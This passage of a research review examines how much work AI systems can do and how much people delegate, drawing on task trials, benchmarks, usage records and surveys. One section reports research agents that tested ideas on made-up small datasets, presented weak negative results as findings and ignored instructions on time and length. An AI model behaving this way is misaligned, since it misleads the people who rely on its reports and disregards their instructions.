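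| As good as an average worker | 8 or more | 49.7% | −0.26 |
| Better than an average worker | 9 | 27.0% | −0.21 |

With a slope of −0.27, a success rate of 60% falls to about 53% when a task takes people ten times longer. It would fall to 17% with METR's average slope of −2.0.

Both the success rate and the slope vary between O\*NET's 22 job families. The table shows six of them.

| Job family | Success rate | Average human time | Slope |
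|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (not significant) |

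In about half of the families, the slope can't be distinguished from zero. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The legal slope is estimated from 600 gradings, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.46, so legal work could easily have the same slope as the whole sample.

Office support presumably contains more routine work than management does, yet its success rate is only 8 percentage points higher. This small gap is weak evidence about routine and open-ended tasks because GPT-5 had already turned every task into a question with a stated goal and all the necessary facts. The high success rate for repair work covers only tasks with a written part, such as explaining a fault, so it doesn't show that a model can carry out repairs.

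These success rates don't measure the share of tasks that have been automated. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes the lead author's warning against reading them as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 remove tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10%, which left 62.6% of O\*NET's tasks. If AI failed at all the removed tasks, a 60% success rate on the rest would be about 38% of all tasks by count. Even then, the written part of a partly physical job would be counted as the whole job.

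An average of 60% can also arise in two ways. Models might succeed every time on 60% of the tasks, so a company could delegate those tasks once it knew which they were. Or they might have a 60% chance of success on every task, so somebody would have to check everything. Each example has one answer from each of five models, which makes it hard to tell where the truth lies between these two cases.

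### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues separated two kinds of progress by comparing models of different ages and sizes. They counted a model as large if its estimated number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, was above 100 billion. The rates below follow from their fitted curves.

| Models | 10-minute tasks | 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2023 or 2024 | 63% | 51% |
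| Released in 2025 | 71% | 60% |
| Small | 63% | 53% |
| Large | 73% | 60% |

Newer models score about 8 points higher on short tasks and 9 points higher on long ones, so the whole curve shifts up without changing its slope. Large models score about 10 points higher on short tasks but only 7 points higher on long ones. The difference remains when the researchers account for age and size together. They suggest that long tasks may require more training in combining smaller pieces of work, which size alone doesn't provide.

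If so, a company that only builds bigger models will improve performance most on short tasks, while the combined changes from one year's models to the next improve performance on tasks of all lengths. But the contrast is modest, and newer models differ from older ones in training data, methods and much else, so the comparison can't identify which change helped with long tasks.

The success rate of each quarter's best models on tasks that take people 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours, the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to "crashing waves", where AI rapidly goes from failing at a group of tasks to completing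 nearly all of them.

The researchers project that by 2030 the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising by the same amount each year and that the slope stays the same. It extends about 15 months of data more than four years into the future, to success rates well above any the researchers observed. A different curve gives similar results, but curve fitting can't show whether the remaining failures will be as easy to remove as the earlier ones.

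Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep growing so quickly. That is reasonable if the main risk is a slowdown. But the projection wouldn't be an upper bound if progress sped up, for example because models started to use tools they didn't have in the trial.

### How fast a task goes from failure to success

The difference between METR's results and the MIT results is easiest to see by asking how long a typical task takes to go from 10% to 90% success. That change raises the log-odds by 2 ln 9, or 4.39. If the slope has size b, the horizon must grow by 4.39/b factors of ten, and each factor of ten is 3.32 doublings. So

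time from 10% to 90% = (4.39 / b) × 3.32 × doubling time

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Between them, the log-odds of success fall by ln 4, or 1.39, while task length grows by a factor of 10.7, so the slope is about −1.35 per tenfold increase in task length. If the horizon doubles every four months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, the success rate on a given task rises from 10% to 90% in about 3.6 years.

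For the best models in the MIT trial, the slope is −0.31 and the doubling time is 2.7 months, so the same formula gives 10.7 years. Combining that doubling time with the slope of −0.27 for all 41 models would give about 12 years, but this would mix figures from different groups of models.

| | Slope | Doubling time | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's average slope | −2.0 | 4 months | 2.4 years |
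| Claude Opus 4.5, older METR tasks | −1.35 | 4 months | 3.6 years |
| Best models in the MIT trial | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 10.7 years |

This is an illustration, since both the slope and the speed of progress could change well within ten years. It also shows why the doubling times aren't comparable. The MIT models have the shorter doubling time but take three times as long to master a task. When the curve is nearly flat, a tiny rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon greatly, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. Taken literally, their slope implies that a model with a 90% horizon of one minute has a 10% horizon of about 350 million years.

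Total automation grows differently under the two slopes. With a steep slope, it grows much as in the moving-boundary model, with task length as the measure of complexity. Automation becomes reliable on short tasks while still failing at almost all long ones, and a worker whose tasks lie just beyond the boundary would have only a few years' warning.

With a flat slope, total automation depends heavily on how reliable a machine has to be before people delegate to it. If checking its work takes little effort, a 60% success rate may be enough, and people could already delegate tasks of almost any length. If they require 90%, then on the fitted MIT trend five-minute tasks pass that level in late 2027 and 24-hour tasks in the second half of 2029. Tasks of nearly all lengths would therefore become acceptable to delegate within two years, compared with 2.7 years in the METR illustration. A rising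 tide can thus produce a sudden jump in delegation, even though the success rate on each task rises slowly. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, which would spread the jump over a longer period.

### Why the slopes disagree

METR's tasks include some that take only seconds and that models almost always complete, which could make its curve look steeper. Mertens and colleagues tested this by re-estimating the slope from the original data of Kwa and colleagues. They got −1.08 with all the tasks and −0.99 without the shortest ones. (Both are flatter than METR's slopes for individual models, presumably because they combine models with very different abilities.)

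Comparing tasks within the same occupation makes the slope in the MIT data even flatter, at −0.17. Mixing occupations therefore isn't hiding a steep slope within them, as it could if AI happened to do better in occupations with longer tasks. Estimating each model separately doesn't produce slopes close to METR's either. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference from METR's results, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's tasks, is only −0.29.

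The human times are a weaker point because the graders estimated them rather than timing the work. Random errors in task length make the measured slope flatter than the true one. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27, and Mertens and colleagues consider that implausible.

That calculation doesn't cover systematic errors. In one example, a grader estimated a week for a task that asks for a nine-month programme to develop future leaders at a manufacturing company. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, calls this estimate much too generous. A week may be right for designing the programme, but writing a 700-word outline might take an afternoon. Suppose graders reported times from five minutes to a 40-hour week, while the written answers would really have taken from five minutes to four hours. The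 same fall in success would then occur over a narrower range of times, and the slope would be −0.43 instead of −0.27, which would close only a small part of the gap.

The format of the tasks is a more convincing explanation. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to write examples that a good answer could cover in three pages, and they replaced any that needed outside files or actions. A ten-minute task and a week-long one therefore both became a short question with a short written answer. In the leadership example, the question gives the budget, staff turnover and working hours. A real training specialist would have to find these out, and perhaps talk to the union. Supplying the facts probably removes more of the difficulty from long tasks than from short ones.

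Errors also have fewer chances to build up in a single written answer. In one of METR's long tasks, an agent has to carry out every step, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Mertens and colleagues similarly suggest that the slope is steeper when longer tasks contain more interdependent steps. A plan for a project has far fewer such steps than the project itself. Mertens and colleagues also argue that the word limit should, if anything, make long tasks look harder, because the model can't write as much as it needs. That would be true if graders compared the answer with a week's work, but the limit would make long tasks easier if graders only asked whether it was a good short answer.

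Grading may add to this effect. *Rising Tides*, a post that a layperson drafted with AI help, suggests that people graded long tasks more charitably or got tired. The post carries little authority, but the concern is reasonable, since a grader can check a restaurant bill in a minute but could need hours to find the flaw in a nine-month programme. A generally low standard can't explain the flat slope, because the slope is no steeper at standards of 8 or 9. But leniency that increases with task length could affect all three standards. The trial has no human-written answers, which could have helped test for this and shown how much human work the same graders would have accepted.

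The post's other criticisms are weaker. It points out that graders on Prolific probably guessed that AI had written the answers, but that could have made them harsher or more lenient. It also objects that the instructions for choosing tasks told GPT-4 to consider technology expected within 12 to 24 months. That would have included tasks too hard for current models, which lowers the success rate rather than inflating it. Removing tasks on which AI could save little time raises it, although nobody knows how this selection changed the slope.

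*New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's announcement of the study, presents sudden gains as the exception across thousands of real-world tasks. The results support this for short written answers to self-contained questions, but they provide little evidence about work in which a machine has to find the information, use several programs and recover from its own mistakes.

### GDPval and the comparison with human work

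OpenAI's GDPval test includes the human comparison that the MIT trial lacks. An expert compares a professional's work with an AI system's work on the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare GDPval's design with that of two other tests, Mercor's APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed from completed freelance projects.

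| | MIT trial | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6,648 | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | GPT-5, from O\*NET | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 11 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Much more than the task needs | What the task needs |
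| Usual output | Short text | Office documents | Text | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Success | Acceptable without edits | Wins or ties against a professional | AI grader checks a list of criteria | At least as good as a professional's work |
| Success rate | 60% (all models) | 74% (best, February 2026) | 30% (best, February 2026) | 15.8% (best, July 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval combines wins in 60% of comparisons with ties in 14%. If two equally good workers tied that often, each would score 57%, so the model was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks. Experts judged which result was better, and both could be good or bad, so the score doesn't measure how much of the model's work was ready to use. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about whether the experts judged as a paying customer would or mainly by appearance.

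Newer models may not all be better at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and a gap of that size means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task compared with Sol's 45, which may explain its lower score. This ranking compares models with each other, so it can't be used to update the 74% figure.

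The tasks in GDPval are also tidier than office work. Each comes with the necessary files and complete instructions, and the AI system submits one result without asking questions or receiving comments. About 5% ask for a forecast or analysis as of a past date, so a system with web access may be able to look up what happened. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI had matched experts on GDPval soon after the test's release but had still had little effect on the economy. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with perfect scores on such tests would change jobs more than eliminate them, and that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

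### Whole freelance projects

The projects in the Remote Labor Index come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They include designing a ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company and drawing floor plans for a redesigned bathroom. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

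When the index appeared, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates for three newer models of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a figure from before evaluators had judged every project.) The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could be chance, but Fable 5's 38 successes are a clear improvement.

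Better models explain only part of the increase. Early systems had one hour and up to $30 for each project, while the newer ones had 24 hours, more professional software and $50 ($150 for Fable 5). A second AI agent also criticised the newer systems' work and sent it back for revision. A company could use the same methods, so the 15.8% is a fair measure of what AI can now do, but the sixfold rise overstates how much the models improved.

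GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval but succeeded on only 2.5% of freelance projects, though the settings differed. Both tests supply what the task needs, so missing information can't explain the gap. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Center for AI Safety found that each tested model's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases.

Another possible explanation is that mistakes accumulate over the parts of a project, as they do over the steps of a computer task. If a system got each part right 74% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 5% of ten-part projects. Consistent with this, evaluators found incomplete work in 36% of the failed projects they analysed. But longer projects presumably have more parts, so they should fail more often if this explanation is right, and they don't.

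The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects mostly ask for visual or audio work. Evaluators judged the work poor in 46% of failures, often describing it as childlike or amateurish. In 15% of failures the parts didn't match, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Current models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

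APEX-Agents shows that the type of output doesn't fully explain how often AI succeeds. Its tasks mostly need a written answer and take people two hours on average, yet the best system succeeded on only 30%. The system has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, which suggests that messiness lowers success in ordinary text work too. However, the developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the 30% may be unusually low for work of this kind.

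The freelance index is also relevant to the dispute about slopes, because its success rates are about the same for short and long projects. Lenient grading is unlikely to be the reason, since evaluators compared each project with a professional's work and rejected most of them. But when success stays below 20% at every length, even a large relative difference between short and long projects is only a few percentage points, and the pattern could change as models improve.

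Checking these projects was nearly as hard for AI as doing them. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on four earlier systems. On newer systems, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models well. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Noticing the mismatch requires opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI systems are still bad at operating such programs. A company that relied on an AI checker could therefore believe it had automated two or three times as much work as clients would accept.

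### Research questions without a known answer

In research, unlike in freelance projects, there is no client who knows roughly what the result should look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test agents on this kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web, but they couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

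The agents did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' ideas were close to the ones the authors had pursued, but the agents tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

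More time would probably not have helped much. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with hours to spare and over half the money unspent. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

The agents had more trouble fixing bad work than recognising it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance, raising many of the same objections that the authors later did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, when they needed to redesign the study or start again. Easy verification is therefore not always enough to automate open-ended work, because the machine must also be able to correct the faults that are found.

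Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Peer review is unreliable even without these biases. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But low scores from confident reviewers are harder to dismiss than a borderline rejection, and Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

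Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three that a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that ordinary reviewers may have just a few hours and know little about the exact question. Their own reviewers had spent months on the question. Their trial tests whether a researcher could hand over a whole project and use the result. It doesn't compare machines with people under equal conditions, because the agents had less than a week.

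Agents can automate much of the work in a project even if they can't complete it alone. Suppose engineering takes half the hours in a research project, and agents can do all of it from a human's design. The automated share is then 50% by working time, but zero if we count only projects that a machine completes alone. Research also gets at most twice as fast, because the human half still takes as long as before.

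## What people and firms delegate: usage records, ratings and surveys

In a trial, the machine attempts every task that researchers choose. At work, people decide what to delegate, and they can keep a task that a machine would do well or hand over one that it does badly. Usage records capture these choices directly, but most records come from companies that sell AI systems and cover only those companies' customers. Ratings and surveys can cover other work and other people, but they collect opinions about delegation instead of observing it.

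### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million exchanges from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Both samples come from one week in November 2025. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic uses Claude to read the anonymised transcripts, match each one to a task in O\*NET, estimate how long a person would need for the task, and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

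Claude also sorts the conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation. In "directive" use, someone states a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and in feedback loops, the user tells Claude what to correct. The other three count as augmentation: learning about a topic, asking for comments on one's own work, and working through a task together in several rounds.

| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
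|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| of which directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, led people to return to working back and forth with Claude after August. But between August and November, Anthropic also changed the model it uses to classify conversations. Models classify somewhat differently, so a swing of four or five points is weak evidence that people changed their behaviour.

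The difference between products is much larger. About three quarters of API exchanges were automation, compared with less than half on Claude.ai. This makes sense because a company that connects its software to Claude usually has no person waiting to reply.

In June, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat and Cowork products with Claude Code, its agent for programming. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for autonomy, meaning how many decisions the user left to it. Translations and calculations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. A user can delegate a translation completely, but the original text leaves little to decide, so the score partly measures how open-ended the output is.

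Comparing the same kind of output across products avoids this problem. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average over all conversations. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they asked for the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet models, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. However, people who open a coding agent may have already decided to delegate, in which case the gap reflects their intention more than the product's effect.

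People seem to stay involved in the most valuable work. In conversations that matched the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

### Whether AI takes on complex work before routine work

Anthropic's January 2026 report supports the claim that the tasks people bring to Claude require more education, on average, than work in the economy as a whole. Some press coverage that month went further and claimed that AI was taking on complex work before routine work, which the report does not support.

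But work that requires schooling can still be routine, and Anthropic's examples include both routine and open-ended tasks. If Claude took over the tasks it is already used for, travel agents would lose trip planning but still buy tickets, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. When Anthropic weighted tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate, the occupations in which Claude could do a large part of the work included both data entry keyers and database architects.

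One week's average also can't show which work came first, but the changes over time suggest a shift towards more routine work. Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points between August and November, to 13% of API use, as companies connected Claude to email, document processing and scheduling. In the March edition, which covers a week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the average Claude.ai conversation concerned slightly lower-paid work than before. It also found that use had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November. Coding continued to move from chat to automated API workflows.

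Older software also skews usage records. Payroll programs and spreadsheets took over much routine work decades ago, so people rarely bring that work to Claude. Claude's users may appear to skip the routine stage only because earlier software had already automated much of it.

### Success on longer tasks and the choice of what to bring

Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on specialised work and on tasks that would take people longer. By its own assessment, Claude completed 78% of requests about managing everyday life, which would take a person 1.8 hours on average, and 61% of software development requests, which would take 3.3 hours. The Decoder reported that Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecasts when it took failures into account.

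Success falls more slowly with task length than in METR's tests. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January report, says that success falls to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human time on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, compared with 2 hours in METR's measurements. The average success rate was also higher on Claude.ai (67%) than on the API (49%). In a chat, the user can break up the task, notice mistakes and ask again. An API record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude may also be judging unfinished work.

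The 19-hour figure therefore measures a person and a machine working together, and it depends on which tasks people bring. Suppose AI can do 90% of short tasks but only 30% of ten-hour tasks, and people have a fair idea of which long ones will work. Out of every 100 long tasks, they bring only the 40 most promising, including 28 of the 30 that AI can do. The records would then show a 70% success rate on long tasks, so success would appear to fall by 20 points instead of 60. This kind of selection makes AI look more capable and its success rate look less sensitive to task length.

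People might instead give Claude mainly the tasks they find too hard. This seems less common, since Anthropic estimates that users could have completed 82% of the software requests and 96% of the everyday ones themselves.

Another weakness is that Claude rates its own success. Anthropic checked its measures against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and claims only that they are directionally accurate. A task with an error that neither Claude nor the user detected would still count as a success.

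Selection affects comparisons between users too. According to PPC Land's report on the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic accounted for task, model, country and purpose. The longer-term users may have learned to give better instructions, but people for whom Claude worked badly are also more likely to have quit before six months. Controlling for the type of task can't separate these explanations, because both concern differences between people.

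The June report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People who used Claude in more automated ways thought it could already do more of their work. They may have learned what Claude can do by delegating to it, or they may delegate because they already thought it was capable.

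About 30% of these respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Most workers would therefore probably say AI can do a smaller share of their work than these respondents did. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and knowledge of their situation.

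### AI companies' records of their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI also track how much of their own research their models do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates work by how large a role Claude plays in it. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

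A modest improvement can move many projects past the threshold for "leading" at about the same time, as with the reliability thresholds in the MIT trial. Claude may already have been doing large parts of the same projects in February, with a person in the lead, so the increase from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that it became 26 times as capable or did 26 times as much of the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* distinguishes routine from open-ended work more clearly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities, so the milestone concerns tasks whose goals people have already chosen.

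*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes these tasks measures what researchers and agents achieve together. Counting only the tasks that agents finished without help would reduce the number of successful tasks of this length counted as delegated by more than half.

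Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Their staff also choose which tasks to delegate, get early access to the newest models, and do work where a computer can check many of the results. The figures are therefore probably higher than they would be in most other workplaces. They are also hard to compare with the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research projects but the original researchers rejected the resulting papers. On Anthropic's scale, a supervised version of the same projects might have counted as work that Claude led.

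### Rating every task, including those nobody brings to AI

Usage records leave out tasks that people never give to AI. The Delegation Divide index avoids this problem by rating every task description in O\*NET. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño asked what publicly available AI agents could do as of October 2026, if they had the goal and the necessary access but no body. The scale has four levels:

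- At level 0, an agent can't do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- At level 1, a person does the task with the AI's help at each step.
- At level 2, an agent can complete substantial parts alone, but a person still has to do an essential step or correct the work before anyone uses it.
- At level 3, an agent can complete the whole task to the standard of a competent worker, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

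Delegation includes level 3 and the part of level 2 where a person only checks the result, so the delegable share of work worldwide is between the index's 2.5% (full) and 35.2% (at least partial).

The models also recorded four barriers: the need for physical presence, a legally accountable person, personal trust, or access to systems and information that an agent wouldn't normally have. The table shows how much of the work in three office groups is delegable and how much of it is affected by two of these barriers.

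| | At least partly delegable | Accountability barrier | Trust barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| Professionals | 69.9% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | 10.8% | 18.0% |

Managers have the largest share of work that agents could do at least in part, although much of that work is open-ended. Clerical workers have by far the largest share of fully delegable work, because their tasks are mostly digital, have a clear goal and end with someone else accepting the result. Agents could do at least part of every task of proof-reading clerks and database designers, but they could complete 68% of the clerks' work and only 6% of the designers'. Open-ended work therefore looks about as automatable as routine work if partial delegation counts, but much less automatable if only full delegation counts. In farming, crafts, machine operation and elementary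 jobs, only 12% to 18% of work is even partly delegable, and the physical barrier affects 86% to 94% of the work.

Two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, rated each task separately. They disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and for those the index used the lower level. Sonnet's ratings alone would put at least partial delegation at 35.3%, and Haiku's would put it at 51.4%. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño told Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it rated as at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8% in a sample of 1,500. Anthropic's ratings of its own research could also be sensitive to wording.

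A co-author and a group of students also rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same level as the index for 71% of the tasks, but they considered 50 tasks fully delegable, and the index put 42 of those at level 2. The disagreement was mostly about whether a person still has to check work that an agent can do from start to finish. The 2.5% figure for full delegation therefore depends heavily on that judgment, and it would be several times larger if it were based on the human raters' answers.

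### Whether full delegation peaks at medium task lengths

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño predicted that agents could fully take over medium-length tasks more often than very short or very long ones. To test this, they fitted a curve to the ratings:

log-odds of full delegation = constant + 0.87 · ln(m) − 0.18 · (ln(m))²

where m is the number of minutes a person needs. The positive first term and negative second term make the curve rise and then fall, with a peak at about 11.8 minutes. Compared with the peak, the odds of full delegation are about a third as high for a one-minute task, 38% as high for a two-hour task and 8% as high for an eight-hour task.

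Their explanation for the long tasks is plausible. A long task has more steps, and a single step that needs a person prevents full delegation. Very short tasks are often parts of a physical or personal activity, such as handing a customer a receipt, and an agent can't do them separately from the rest of that activity.

But this means the rise on the left side of the curve may have little to do with length. The regression doesn't account for the kind of work, so the peak could disappear if it compared only digital tasks. The models also estimated the times themselves, in the same answer as the level. A model that rates a task as easy to delegate may also give a low estimate of how long a person would need. And a curve of this shape is always symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it can't show whether the share really drops for short tasks or is flat up to about 20 minutes. The test is better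 evidence that long tasks are hard to delegate *fully* than that 12 minutes is the best length.

### Managers choosing between AI and a new employee

Employers' decisions depend on more than what an agent can do. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined needing extra capacity for entry-level work over the long term. For a random half, the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. For the others, it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

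| Average answer on a scale of 1 to 5 | Standardised work | Effect of complex work |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring | 3.21 | −0.54 |
| Importance of human review | 4.32 | +0.15 |

The first effect is substantial, at 0.49 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, without adjustment for differences between the firms. The second is much smaller, partly because managers already rated review as very important for standardised work, which left little room for an increase.

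"Complex" here means open-ended and probably harder to verify. Neither description includes how long the work takes, so the experiment provides evidence about openness that the task-length studies can't. But it can't show which part of the description mattered, because judgement, context and problem-solving changed together.

Only about 12% of the firms that received the questionnaire answered it, and two thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week. If firms that like AI were more likely to reply, the average willingness of 3.21 is too high. This bias is less of a concern for the effect of complexity, because each firm received a randomly chosen description. Firms could also answer that they already used AI for such tasks, and most that did so are missing from the five-point scale. If more firms gave that answer for standardised work, the true effect is larger than 0.54,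 but only slightly, because at most 64 firms are missing from the scale for any reason.

The managers also stated their intentions without having to pay for the software, find out whether it worked or turn down an applicant. The experiment shows how they rank the two kinds of work, but it can't be used to predict how many employees they would do without.

### What users want to keep for themselves

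People may want to keep a task even when a machine could do all of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if AI could do all of it. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of work and everyday life, on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

| | Average | None | The entire amount |
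|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Work tasks averaged 1.96, close to "a moderate amount", and people wanted to hand over the entire task in 11% of cases, compared with 15% across all nine areas. The question assumes the machine can do the task, so limits on its ability alone can't explain the other 85% of cases, though some respondents may not have believed the assumption.

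Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. After accounting for other differences, Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more. Each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with wanting 0.08 points less, and concern about privacy had no measurable association. These are correlations between answers that the same person gave in one sitting, so they don't prove that more trust would cause more delegation.

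Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task. Two thirds of the usable answers described help or collaboration, almost half described the AI acting on its own, and a quarter described both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but get approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want AI to do the work while they keep the final decision. But only 8.8% of answers included an explicit request for review or approval, so the evidence that people generally want to keep control is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Some people may have taken review for granted and not mentioned it.

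Everyone in this survey had used AI, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. People who avoid AI would presumably want to delegate less, so the averages are probably too high for the whole population. Respondents couldn't choose which tasks to judge, so the comparison between areas avoids the self-selection that weakens usage records.

### Why delegation lags behind ability

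Checking is the cost that most clearly separates what a machine can do from what it pays to delegate. Suppose a person needs a time T to do a task, s to explain it to a machine and c to check the result. The machine succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the task after all. Delegating saves time on average if

s + c + (1 − p) · T < T, which means p > (s + c) / T

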